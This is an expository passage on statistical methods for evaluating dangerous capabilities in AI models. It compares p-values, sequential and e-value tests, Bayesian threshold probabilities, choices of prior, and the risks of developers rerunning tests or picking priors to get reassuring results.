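The test clears a model that fails every task after 20 tasks, and rejects one that solves the first two immediately, because 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16. If the true rate is 8%, the test ends after 39 tasks on average and clears the model about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for the fixed test of 50 tasks. However, the developer can't say beforehand how long the test will take, and an unlucky run can go well past 50 tasks.

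### Testing for many capabilities

Model reports cover many capabilities, and each additional test raises the chance of at least one false positive. Patra and Jha simulated studies with 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, and 64% of the studies produced at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which reduced that figure to about 5%. But when three of the effects were real, the corrected tests detected only 1.3 of them on average, compared with 2.4 for uncorrected tests.

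Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni corrections for negative claims, along with the related Simes correction. Vaccaro and colleagues advise leniency, because strict corrections can hide real risks, and want reports to include both corrected and uncorrected p-values. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different null hypotheses. A correction makes it harder to raise an alarm when the null hypothesis is "no uplift", and harder to clear a model when it is "dangerous".

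Whether a correction is needed in the second case depends on the decision. If a developer may release a model only after it passes the tests for all ten dangerous capabilities, no correction is needed. A model that is over the threshold on even one capability could be released only if it got a lucky result on that test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the report instead lists whichever capabilities passed, and readers rely on each entry separately, the chance of at least one wrong entry could be as high as 40%. A Bonferroni correction would keep that chance to at most 5%, but for a 1% threshold it would raise the minimum number of clean trials per capability from 299 to 528.

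### Rerunning a test until it passes

The 5% error rate applies to a single test planned in advance. Suppose a developer whose model is exactly at the threshold runs the 50-task test, fails, draws 50 new tasks and tries again. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 39%. The developer could then publish the passing run with a correctly calculated p-value, and readers could not tell that earlier runs had failed.

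Checking the results repeatedly as they accumulate has a similar effect. Patra and Jha simulated trials of the reading app in which it had no effect. The district checked after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. It wrongly found an effect in 37.6% of trials, compared with 5.1% when it checked only once, at the end. With no limit on the number of checks, a researcher is certain to get a significant result eventually.

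Many Bayesians answer that the problem is with p-values, because they can depend on when the developer planned to stop testing, even if the model, tasks and answers are the same. Suppose the developer in the running example had planned to continue until the model solved four tasks, and the fourth success came on task 50. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴⁶ under either plan, so the posterior is the same, and with the uniform prior the threshold probability is still 1.6%. But the p-value is now the probability that the fourth success takes 50 tasks or more, which is 0.7% rather than 1.8%.

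*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes researchers who test a treatment on 50 patients, get p = 0.1, and tell their boss only that the result is promising but not conclusive. The boss offers to pay for 30 more patients, but cancels the offer after hearing the p-value. The trial ends with 50 patients, as planned. The p-value is still invalid if the boss would have extended the trial after some other result, because it depends on what the researchers would have done with data they never saw. An AI developer's p-value is invalid for the same reason if the developer would have ordered more tests after a worse score, and the developer may not realize this.

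The Bayesian answer rests on the likelihood principle, according to which the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data about θ. By this principle, a Bayesian analysis remains valid after early stopping if it uses all the data. The principle doesn't justify using only the best of ten runs, because the other nine are also data.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, rejects the principle. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it were it false. How the data were produced is then part of the evidence. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo objects to treating stopping rules as the researcher's private intentions, because they affect the test's ability to reveal an error. If the developer ran the test once, a model with θ = 20% would have scored more than 4 in 50 with a probability of 98%, so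 the claim that θ is lower has passed a demanding test. If 4 in 50 was the lowest of ten runs, the probability that such a model would have scored more than 4 in 50 on all ten is 83%.

According to a review of Mayo's 2018 book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she considers a low long-run error rate necessary for a good inference but not sufficient. The particular claim must also have survived a serious attempt to prove it wrong, and a claim can be probable without having done so. An executive might think it very probable that a small model can't design a pathogen, although nobody has tested whether it can. Mayo would say that this belief, however reasonable, is no substitute for a test. Mayo (2025) agrees with her critics that much of the dispute is about whether a method's error probabilities should still count once the results are in.

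In the running example, suppose a Bayesian developer with the uniform prior checks after every task and clears the model as soon as the threshold probability falls below 5%. This can first happen after 13 straight failures, which a model exactly at the 20% threshold has a 5.5% chance of producing. By the 50th task, the developer will have cleared such a model in 14% of tests, compared with 4.8% for a developer who checks only once, at the end. The Bayesian can reply that a model exactly at the threshold is the worst case, and that if success rates really were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, fewer than 5% of the models cleared would be over the threshold, whatever the stopping rule. That is correct, but it is a guarantee only for someone who accepts the prior. Patra and Jha make the same distinction and recommend simulating error rates when planning sequential Bayesian studies.

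### Tests that allow repeated looks

E-values, which statisticians have developed mostly since 2020, control the Type I error rate without a fixed plan. Chugg and colleagues explain them as a bet against the null hypothesis. A statistician starts with $1 and may stake it on each new result, at odds that give no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true. The e-value is the number of dollars the statistician has when the betting stops. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how often the statistician looks at the results or why the betting stops. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 therefore gives a Type I error rate of at most 5%.

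The likelihood ratio from Wald's test is such a bet. The money grows by 15% with each failed task and shrinks by 60% with each solved one. If θ is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.15 = 1, so the statistician makes no profit on average. If θ is higher, the statistician loses money on average. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this way of betting is Wald's test without the lower limit. It also shows that e-values are formally equivalent to methods that medical statisticians use for trials whose design changes along the way.

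After 4 successes in 50, the e-value is 15.9, which isn't enough to clear the model even though p is 0.018, because being free to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. But the developer may continue testing, and two more failed tasks would bring the e-value to 21. A government institute could also run its own test and multiply its e-value by the developer's 15.9. If it gave the model 20 new tasks and the model solved one, the institute's e-value would be 5.7 and the combined figure about 90. This would be valid even if the institute had decided to run the test only because the developer's result looked promising, which ordinary p-values don't allow.

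In Patra and Jha's simulation, using an e-value cut the false positive rate from 37.6% to 2.2%, but it took longer to detect real effects. When the app raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the e-value detected the improvement by 200 pupils per group in 21% of trials, while a test planned for that sample size would have detected it in 52%. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-value had detected it in 92% of trials. If trials are expensive and the evaluator can commit to a sample size in advance, the test with a fixed sample size is the better choice.

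Red-teamers, who search for ways to make a model fail, can rarely fix a plan in advance, because they choose each prompt based on earlier answers. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) apply e-values to this kind of search, testing two null hypotheses at once. The first is that the model meets a performance target on every sizeable group of inputs, and rejecting it means the model has failed. The second is that the auditor's search will find a group on which the model falls short, and rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit.

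In simulations by Zhou and colleagues where the model had a known weakness, an auditor who knew where to look could reach a verdict after 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with weak search plans often passed the flawed models. The tests were working correctly, since the models had survived those particular audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake a pass for proof of robustness. An auditor can stop early after finding a fault, but they also prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a model before the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance.

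### A known error rate for regulators

The case for keeping tests is strongest for a regulator that judges many reports from developers it has no particular reason to trust. Suppose 200 reports arrive in a year, and 40 of them concern models at or over the threshold. If the regulator clears only models that solve 5 or fewer of 50 tasks, it should expect to clear at most two of the 40 by mistake. It doesn't need to know how many models are at or over the threshold to apply this rule, and the developers' beliefs about their models don't affect the error rate. Drug regulators have long relied on error rates in the same way.

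A rule based on posterior probabilities gives no such assurance if developers choose the priors. A developer whose prior is equivalent to having watched the model fail 20 tasks in a row could report a probability below 5% that the model has reached the threshold after as many as 8 successes in 50. A model exactly at the 20% threshold scores 8 or fewer in 31% of tests. A regulator could fix the prior itself, or it could check how often a Bayesian rule gives the wrong result for a model at the threshold, which would still mean relying on an error rate.

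The assurance covers the share of dangerous models that the regulator clears, not the share of cleared models that are dangerous. If nearly all the models submitted were over the threshold, most of the cleared models might be over it too. The assurance also holds only if developers report every run and fix the number of tasks, or a valid stopping rule, before they start. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes keep a confidential register of study plans, with independent review before data collection, since publishing the plans could reveal dangerous methods. A regulator with access to such a register could ask about failed runs that a developer left out when it published a success.

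## Credible intervals and the probability of exceeding a threshold

A Bayesian analysis of the running example uses the same 50 results and the same likelihood as the tests above. The developer adds a prior and gets a posterior for θ instead of an error rate for a procedure.

### From 4 successes in 50 to a posterior

If the tasks are independent, each sequence of 4 passes and 46 fails has probability θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴⁶. The number of such sequences doesn't depend on θ, so it cancels when the posterior is rescaled.

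For the prior, statisticians usually choose a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. With a = b = 1 the density is the same at every θ, which is the uniform prior. Multiplying a beta prior by the likelihood just adds the exponents:

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ × θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴⁶ = θᵃ⁺⁴⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺⁴⁶⁻¹

The posterior is therefore another beta distribution, with the successes added to a and the failures added to b. Starting from the uniform prior, the developer gets Beta(5, 47). It peaks at the observed score of 8%, and its mean is 5/52, or 9.6%.

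The area under θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴⁶ between 0 and 1 is 1/11,745,300, so the developer multiplies by 11,745,300 to make the total probability one. The threshold probability is the part of the area above 20%:

P(θ > 0.2) = 11,745,300 × ∫₀.₂¹ θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴⁶ dθ = 0.0159

This number can also be found without calculus. The fifth smallest of 51 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 follows the Beta(5, 47) distribution, and it is above 0.2 exactly when no more than four of the 51 numbers are below 0.2. So the threshold probability equals the chance that a model with a 20% success rate would solve 4 or fewer of 51 tasks.

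A credible interval is a range that contains θ with a stated posterior probability. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end of Beta(5, 47) gives a 95% credible interval from 3.3% to 18.9%. Some analysts prefer the highest posterior density interval, which is the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Here it runs from about 2.6% to 17.6%.

Given the 50 results, there is a 95% probability that θ is between 3.3% and 18.9%, and a 1.6% probability that it is above 20%. These probabilities are about this model, not about repetitions of the study. They depend on the uniform prior, how the developer prompted and equipped the model, and the assumption that the tasks are independent. A Bayesian analysis has to account for clustering, just as a frequentist one does. If the tasks were ten families of five, with the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the 50 results would carry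 only as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the probability that θ is above 20% would be roughly 16%.

### Why the p-value is so close

The p-value of 1.8% is the chance that a model with a 20% success rate would solve 4 or fewer of 50 tasks. The threshold probability of 1.6% equals the chance that the same model would solve 4 or fewer of 51. With a uniform prior, the threshold probability is therefore the p-value that one more failed task would give. The two numbers are always close with this prior and a reasonable number of tasks, but a different prior could separate them widely. For 9 successes in 50, the p-value is 44% and the threshold probability under the uniform prior is 42%.

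With a flat prior, the p-value equals the probability that θ exceeds the threshold if scores follow a bell curve around θ whose width doesn't depend on θ. The p-value is the area at or below the score of 8% under a curve centred on the 20% threshold. The threshold probability is the area above 20% under a curve of the same width centred on 8%. Each area begins 12 points from the centre of its curve, so the two are equal by symmetry. For a success rate, the width changes with θ, so they are only approximately equal.

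Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, examined how far this agreement extends for "impartial" priors, which give equal probability to each side of the threshold. They proved that, among those that are symmetric and peak at the threshold, the lowest posterior probability of the null hypothesis equals the p-value, provided that the measurement error is well behaved and the data count against the null. The posterior probability approaches this minimum as the prior becomes flatter. An impartial prior concentrated near the threshold gives a higher probability, so for a reader with such a prior, the p-value understates the probability of the null.

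The uniform prior in the running example isn't impartial in this sense, because it puts 80% of its probability above the threshold. But it is flat from roughly 2% to 25%, the range of success rates that fit the data at all well, and a prior's shape outside that range has little effect on the posterior.

Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, take the equivalence as a reason to keep using p-values, since p-values then have a Bayesian interpretation in one-sided tests. This defence is reasonable for readers who would accept a flat prior, but the p-value leaves out any real information a reader has about the model.

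### Where p-values and posteriors disagree

The agreement does not hold when the null hypothesis is that an effect has one exact value. Uplift studies test such a hypothesis when their null is that the effect of access to a model is exactly zero.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, describe a long series of drug trials in which half of the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials with a two-sided p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% test useless drugs, and typically the share is nearer to half. This is because a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is at most 3.7 times as probable for an effective drug as for a useless one. A strongly effective drug would usually produce a much smaller p-value.

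Sellke and colleagues also derive a general bound. If the null hypothesis is true, all p-values from 0 to 1 are equally probable, so their density is 1. If it is false, small p-values are more common, and they represent this by a density of ξpᶝ⁻¹, written out as ξ × p^(ξ − 1), with ξ between 0 and 1. The observed p-value is most probable under the alternative when ξ = −1/ln p. Putting that value in gives the smallest possible likelihood ratio of the null hypothesis to the alternative:

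B = −e × p × ln p, for p below 1/e (about 0.37)

For p = 0.05, B is 0.41. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally probable should still give the null hypothesis a probability of at least 0.41/1.41, or 29%. For p = 0.01 the minimum is 11%, and for p = 0.001 it is 1.8%.

The bound depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. James Berger and Thomas Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, cite a calculation that lets the analyst choose the most favourable alternative, without restriction, after seeing the data. Even that gives the null hypothesis a 13% probability at p = 0.05. Sellke and colleagues intend their formula for exact hypotheses, not one-sided ones. It would be a mistake to apply it to the running example, where it would turn a p-value of 1.8% into a probability of 17%.

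The disagreement comes from the lump of prior probability on a single value. Casella and Roger Berger argue that such a prior is biased towards the null hypothesis, so a similar bias in the posterior is unsurprising. James Berger and Sellke reply that an exact null hypothesis often approximates a narrow range of values, and that a lump of probability on that range can be quite realistic.

### Lindley's paradox

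The disagreement can become extreme with larger samples. Suppose a model is known to solve exactly half of a very large pool of tasks, and its developer asks whether an update has changed that rate. The developer gives a 50% prior probability to no change and spreads the other 50% evenly over all success rates. The table shows three results, each just significant at the 5% level.

| Number of tasks | Score after the update | Two-sided p-value | Posterior probability of no change |
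|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | 0.05 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 50.98% | 0.05 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.098% | 0.05 | 99% |

In the last row, a frequentist would reject the hypothesis of no change, while this Bayesian would be almost certain that it is true. Under the prior, if the update had changed the success rate, every score from 0 to 100% was equally probable, so a score within a tenth of a point of 50% would be very unlikely. If the update had changed nothing, a score that close to 50% would be ordinary.

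*A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the null hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95%, even if its prior probability was quite small. Harold Jeffreys had made this phenomenon central to his theory of testing in the late 1930s, according to an abstract by Wagenmakers and Ly in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Bayesian Spectacles).

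*Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) replaces the exact hypothesis with two one-sided ones, which removes the conflict under non-informative priors. With a uniform prior that puts no extra probability on exactly 50%, the million results in the table would give a probability of about 97.5% that the success rate had risen, which matches the p-value.

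The right analysis depends on whether "no change" is a serious possibility. Sellke and colleagues, citing work by James Berger and Delampady, note that an exact value approximates a narrow range well if the range extends less than a quarter of a standard error on either side. With a million tasks, a quarter of a standard error is about 0.01 percentage points. A change to the software that serves the model might well have an effect that small, but retraining the model almost certainly wouldn't.

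Lindley's paradox therefore does not count against the p-value in the running example, because nobody has a reason to think that the model's success rate is exactly 20%. It does matter for claims of no uplift or no change. A report that gives a posterior probability for such a claim should also state the range of effects that the alternative hypothesis allows, because widening that range raises the posterior probability of no effect.

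### The probability that one model beats another

Some questions that are awkward to answer with significance tests are easy to answer with posteriors. Suppose the model's successor solves 9 of 50 tasks, drawn separately from the same pool, so its posterior is Beta(10, 42). The developer can estimate the probability that the successor is better by repeatedly drawing a success rate from each model's posterior and counting how often the successor's is higher, which gives 93%.

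The two 95% credible intervals, 3.3% to 18.9% and about 10% to 31%, overlap a good deal, but there is still fairly strong evidence that the models differ. If both models attempted the same 50 tasks, the developer should compare them task by task. This usually gives a more precise answer because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to competition mathematics, where a benchmark may have only 30 questions but a model can attempt each one many times. Developers often report Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The paper proposes replacing it with a posterior for the model's average success rate.

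Their method also allows more than two outcomes, such as correct, partly correct and refused. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to this case. With a uniform prior, the evaluator adds one to the count of each outcome, so an outcome that occurred c times in N attempts at a question, with K possible outcomes, has an estimated probability of (c + 1)/(N + K). The evaluator gives each outcome a weight, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a partly correct one, and averages the weighted probabilities over all the questions. This gives a posterior mean μ, and a similar formula gives its standard deviation σ. When there are many questions, the probability that the model with the higher mean really is better is approximately

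Φ(z), where z = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A z of 1.645 gives a probability of 95%.

Hariri and colleagues compared 11 models on four sets of competition problems, with 80 attempts at each question. They measured how many attempts it took for the ranking to match the final 80-attempt ranking and stay that way. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, this took 44 attempts on average with their method and about 70 with the best version of Pass@k. On problems from a 2025 competition at Brown University, it took 27 with their method and about 49 with Pass@k. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the ranking often did not settle within 80 attempts.

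Their method beats Pass@k because it uses the proportion of correct attempts, not just whether any of k attempts succeeded. The prior doesn't contribute to the improvement, since Hariri and colleagues prove that ranking models by posterior mean under a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy. For right-or-wrong answers, the posterior mean is (N × accuracy + 1)/(N + 2), which leaves the order unchanged. The comparison favours their method because the final ranking used as the standard was also based on average accuracy, but their method also converged faster in simulations with known success rates.

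The measure of uncertainty is the more useful contribution. In one simulation, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 attempts at each question, the scores put the models in the right order only 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model. A follow-up covering 20 models, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026), suggests reporting the probability that one model is better than another instead of ranking by score alone, which is unreliable when models are nearly tied.

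These probabilities apply only to the particular questions in the benchmark. With enough attempts, σ shrinks towards zero even if there are only 30 questions, but a different set of 30 might reverse the order of the models. An executive who wants to know which model is better at mathematics in general needs an analysis that also treats the questions as a sample.

### Pooling across tasks and domains

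When an evaluator has a few results from each of several domains, analysing each domain separately gives noisy estimates, while merging them all hides any differences. A hierarchical model assumes that the domains' success rates come from a shared distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and moves each domain's estimate towards the shared mean. This adjustment, called partial pooling, is largest for domains with little data.

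Suppose the 50 tasks in the running example came from ten domains, with five tasks each, and two of the four successes were in virology. The raw virology score is 40%. If the shared distribution has a mean of 8% and carries as much weight as ten tasks, the pooled estimate is (2 + 0.8)/(5 + 10), or 19%. The probability that the virology success rate exceeds 20% is 90% with a uniform prior and no pooling, but about 40% with pooling.

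If the domains are alike, the two virology successes were probably luck, and pooling has prevented a false alarm. But if the model is unusually good at virology, pooling has made a dangerous ability look acceptable. Five tasks are too few to tell which is true, so a safety report that uses partial pooling should show the unpooled scores too.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for models of this kind, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Its first example analyses the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, to 1,257 coding problems and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rate is 47% for coding (95% interval: 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

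The overall score shows the effect of the hierarchy more clearly. Merging all the answers gives about 78%, which mostly reflects reasoning because there are over five times as many reasoning questions as coding problems. The hierarchical estimate is about two-thirds, midway between the two domain scores, and its interval is wide enough to include both. Only the merged score would exceed a 75% threshold for overall ability. Part of this difference comes from weighting the domains equally, which a simple average of the two scores would also do. The wide interval is harder to get with simpler methods, and it is appropriate because results from two domains are a poor guide to performance in a third.

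Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their own intervals and could lead to overconfidence. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one standard error against a 95% interval. The usual 95% confidence interval for the coding score, 44.2% to 49.8%, is almost the same as theirs. When they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o, conventional tests and the hierarchical model also gave similar differences. With thousands of independent results, the choice of method hardly affects such conclusions.

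Accounting for differences between tasks matters more when evaluating agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 such tasks. For most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Ten attempts at one of these tasks therefore give little more information than a single attempt, and an analysis that treated all 11,650 as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, fitted the results better than one that did not.

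They also recommend calling two models equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe. Suppose a developer tests a second model on only five tasks and it fails all of them. With a uniform prior, its narrowest 95% interval runs from 0% to 39%, which contains the running example's 2.6% to 17.6%. The models would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second could easily be over the 20% threshold. As with equivalence tests, the evaluator first has to decide how large a difference would matter, and can then compute the posterior probability that the difference is smaller.

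### What the threshold probability adds to a one-sided interval

The second premise of the argument for threshold probabilities is that confidence intervals and p-values don't give decision-makers the probability they need. A defender of confidence intervals could answer that a one-sided bound comes close enough. In the running example, the 95% upper confidence bound is 17.4%, and the corresponding credible bound is 17.1%.

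A bound at a fixed 95% level shows that the threshold is outside the interval, but not how high the confidence level could go before the interval reached it. The defender can fix this by varying the level. The 99% upper confidence bound is 21.5%, and the bound is 20% at a confidence level of 98.2%, which is 100% minus the p-value. So the developer could report 98.2% confidence that the success rate is no higher than 20%, while a Bayesian would report a probability of 98.4%. The two statements have different meanings, but they are very unlikely to lead an executive to different decisions about releasing the model.

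The premise is therefore true, but for a simple test with a flat prior it is a weak reason to change what reports contain. It is a stronger reason when there is good prior information, which the confidence bound ignores, or when a question combines several uncertain quantities. For example, the posteriors directly give the probability that at least one of ten domains is over its threshold, or that a new model is better than the old one by at least ten points. A frequentist would usually need a separate procedure for each question.

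A credible interval also shows how far below the threshold the success rate could plausibly be, which the threshold probability does not. A developer who saw 173 successes in 1,000 tasks would get a threshold probability of about 1.6%, as with 4 successes in 50. But the 95% credible interval would run from about 15% to just under 20%, whereas after 4 successes in 50 it starts at 3.3%. The larger test shows that the model is close to the threshold and may well cross it if users can get slightly better performance out of it than the testers did.

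Luettgau and colleagues argue that evaluators need probabilistic criteria instead of a comparison between a single score and a threshold, because if the threshold is 25%, most people would be about as concerned by a score of 24.9% as by one of 25.1%. A threshold probability is a probabilistic criterion, but it has the same sharp cutoff, since it includes the posterior probability of true rates just above the threshold and excludes that of rates just below it. Publishing the credible interval as well would reduce this problem. A graph of the whole posterior would reduce it further, since readers could find the probability of exceeding any threshold they chose.

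## Choosing the prior and who should choose it

The threshold probability of 1.6% in the running example depends on the uniform prior. Someone who thinks the model is weak might start from Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%, while someone who thinks it is strong might start from Beta(4, 6), which has a mean of 40%. The table shows what each would conclude from 4 successes in 50 and from a more worrying 9 in 50.

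| Prior | Probability that θ exceeds 20%, before the test | After 4 of 50 | After 9 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 19) | 1.4% | 0.09% | 9% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 80% | 1.6% | 42% |
| Beta(4, 6) | 91% | 7.5% | 60% |

After 4 successes, the highest answer is more than 80 times the lowest. The difference would matter to an executive who would release a model only if the probability were below 5%, but not to one whose limit was 10%. After 9 successes, the choice of prior matters to almost anyone. The two informed priors aren't extreme. A person who started from the uniform prior would arrive at Beta(1, 19) after watching a model fail 18 tasks, or at Beta(4, 6) after seeing three successes and five failures.

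Under the uniform prior, the threshold probability before the test is 80% only because of where the threshold lies on the scale, so the prior is less neutral than it looks. A developer could instead give each side of the threshold a probability of 50%, spread evenly within that side. The same 4 successes would then give a threshold probability of 0.4%, a quarter of the figure under the uniform prior.

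A prior that is uniform for one quantity also may not be uniform for another. The chance that the model solves two tasks in a row is θ², which is below 25% whenever θ is below 50%. A uniform prior on θ therefore gives a 50% probability that θ² is below 25%, while a uniform prior on θ² gives a 25% probability. Someone who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about θ², so they have no reason to prefer either prior.

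Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing priors that gives consistent answers however the analyst expresses the rate. For a success rate, the rule gives Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0 and 100% than the uniform prior does. With 4 successes in 50, this prior gives a threshold probability of about 1%. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are the usual candidates for an "objective" prior, one that doesn't represent anybody's opinion. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior in the code they supply for small evaluations. The Stanford statistician Bradley Efron warned in *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Scientists*, his 2004 address as president of the American Statistical Association, that a prior that looks uninformative often pushes the answer subtly in one direction.

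### Priors after a test with no failures

The choice between these two priors hardly matters for 4 successes in 50, but it matters a lot when the count is zero. Suppose again that a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts and the developer wants to claim a harm rate below 1 in 1,000. With the uniform prior, the probability that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 is 0.999⁵²¹, or 59%.

| Prior for the harm rate | Probability that it exceeds 1 in 1,000, before the test | After 520 clean prompts |
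|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.9% | 59% |
| Jeffreys | 98% | 31% |
| Every power of ten equally plausible, down to 1 in a million | 50% | 8% |
| Every power of ten equally plausible, down to 1 in a billion | 33% | 4% |

Four successes in 50 count against both very low and high rates, but a clean test counts only against high ones. It can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a billion, so the prior alone determines how probability is divided between them. The uniform prior is an especially odd choice here, since it makes the developer almost certain before the test that the model does harm more than once in 1,000 prompts.

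More testing would help, but the amount needed also depends on the prior. To bring the probability below 5%, the developer needs 2,994 clean prompts with the uniform prior, about 1,900 with the Jeffreys prior, and fewer than 800 with the prior that stops at 1 in a million. An exact frequentist test at the 5% level needs 2,995.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that an assessor usually knows only a few things about a system but has to supply a complete prior distribution, and so picks a shape that seems plausible or makes the mathematics easy. That shape contains assumptions the assessor can't justify. These assumptions do little harm when there are plenty of data, but with few or no failures they can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions. Negative claims about AI systems often rest on tests with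 few or no failures.

### Whose opinion counts

A developer can often determine the conclusion by choosing the prior. Suppose the model solves 9 of 50 tasks and the developer says that the model's predecessor failed 25 similar tasks. Adding those failures to a uniform prior lowers the threshold probability from 42% to 4.5%. The developer might sincerely believe that the old results are relevant, but an executive who saw only the 4.5% couldn't tell whether it did.

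Efron objected that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't care about Pfizer's prior opinion of its new drug, although Pfizer may care very much about it when planning its research. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company should use everything the company knows, including hunches, to decide which test to run next, but a regulator has to reach a conclusion that people who distrust the company can also accept.

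In *Objections to Bayesian statistics*, Gelman (2008) collected the strongest arguments he could find against his own approach. The article grew out of an April Fool's post and is written in the voice of an imagined opponent. The opponent argues that anyone who really believed a Bayesian's prior could give the Bayesian the data and ask for the posterior, instead of doing their own analysis. The opponent also finds it suspicious that the right prior is so often a mathematically convenient one, such as the beta distribution.

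Gelman's opponent, borrowing from the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg, asks why anyone should bother with a weak prior or collect new data if the prior is strong, and says that Bayesians seem to avoid the issue when the prior is somewhere in between. The running example supports the objection to weak priors, since the uniform prior gives nearly the same number as the p-value. The objection to in-between priors is less fair. Such a prior is useful when a test is too small to settle the question and there is other evidence, and readers can object to that evidence if the report describes it.

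The usual reply is that frequentist analyses involve choices too. Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, argue that subjectivity also enters at points other than the prior. Analysts decide which data to exclude, how to code an outcome and which set of hypothetical repetitions defines a probability. The 5% significance level is also a choice. Gelman and Hennig would ask about more specific virtues, such as whether an analysis is transparent, impartial and stable under reasonable changes, instead of arguing about whether it is objective.

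The running example supports them. Allowing for correlation within families of tasks raised the p-value from 0.018 to about 0.11. Switching from the uniform prior to Beta(4, 6) changes the threshold probability by less than that. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could get one by treating related tasks as independent, without mentioning a prior.

Deborah Mayo disagrees that this puts all methods in the same position. In *(Full) Excerpt of Excursion 4 Tour I* (2019), a passage from her book on severe testing, she grants that people make many choices when they collect and analyse data, but argues that a method shows its objectivity by how it deals with the threats those choices create. The correlation and the prior differ in this respect. If tasks come in families, the results contain evidence of how strongly they are correlated, which a critic can use to challenge the analysis. The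 50 results can suggest that a prior was badly wrong, but they can't show which prior is right.

Choices are unavoidable, but outsiders can check some more easily than others, so it is important to know who chose the prior, when, and on what evidence.

### Ways to limit the developer's choice

A developer that publishes its prior before a test can't adjust it after seeing a bad score. This is one reason drug regulators ask companies to agree on priors with them before a Bayesian trial. But a developer could still commit to a favourable prior. After 9 successes in 50, a developer using Beta(1, 19) would report a 9% probability that its model is over the threshold, while the uniform prior gives 42%. Publishing priors does let outsiders keep a record of how accurate they were. If a developer gave each of 100 models a 1.4% prior probability of being over the threshold, and larger tests later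 showed that ten were, outsiders would have good reason to distrust its next prior. Such records would be useful even for honest developers, because subjective priors are often overconfident, as Gelman and Hennig note.

**A regulator could set the prior.** This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but a regulator usually knows less about the model, and a single official prior would suit some models badly. With enough cases, the regulator could estimate the prior from results rather than opinion, an approach called empirical Bayes. Efron illustrates it with a study that compared the activity of 3,226 genes in two kinds of breast tumour. For 36 of the genes, the test statistic had a particular high value. If no genes had differed between the tumours, about 9 would have had that value, so roughly a quarter of the 36 were probably false discoveries, an estimate that didn't require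 guessing in advance how many genes differed.

A regulator with results from hundreds of models could estimate the spread of success rates in a similar way. The estimate would be a suitable prior for a new model only if that model resembled the old ones. Gelman's imagined opponent complains that statisticians treat the 50 US states as interchangeable, when anyone who has lived in a few of them knows they are different. Models from different companies and years may have even less in common than the states do.

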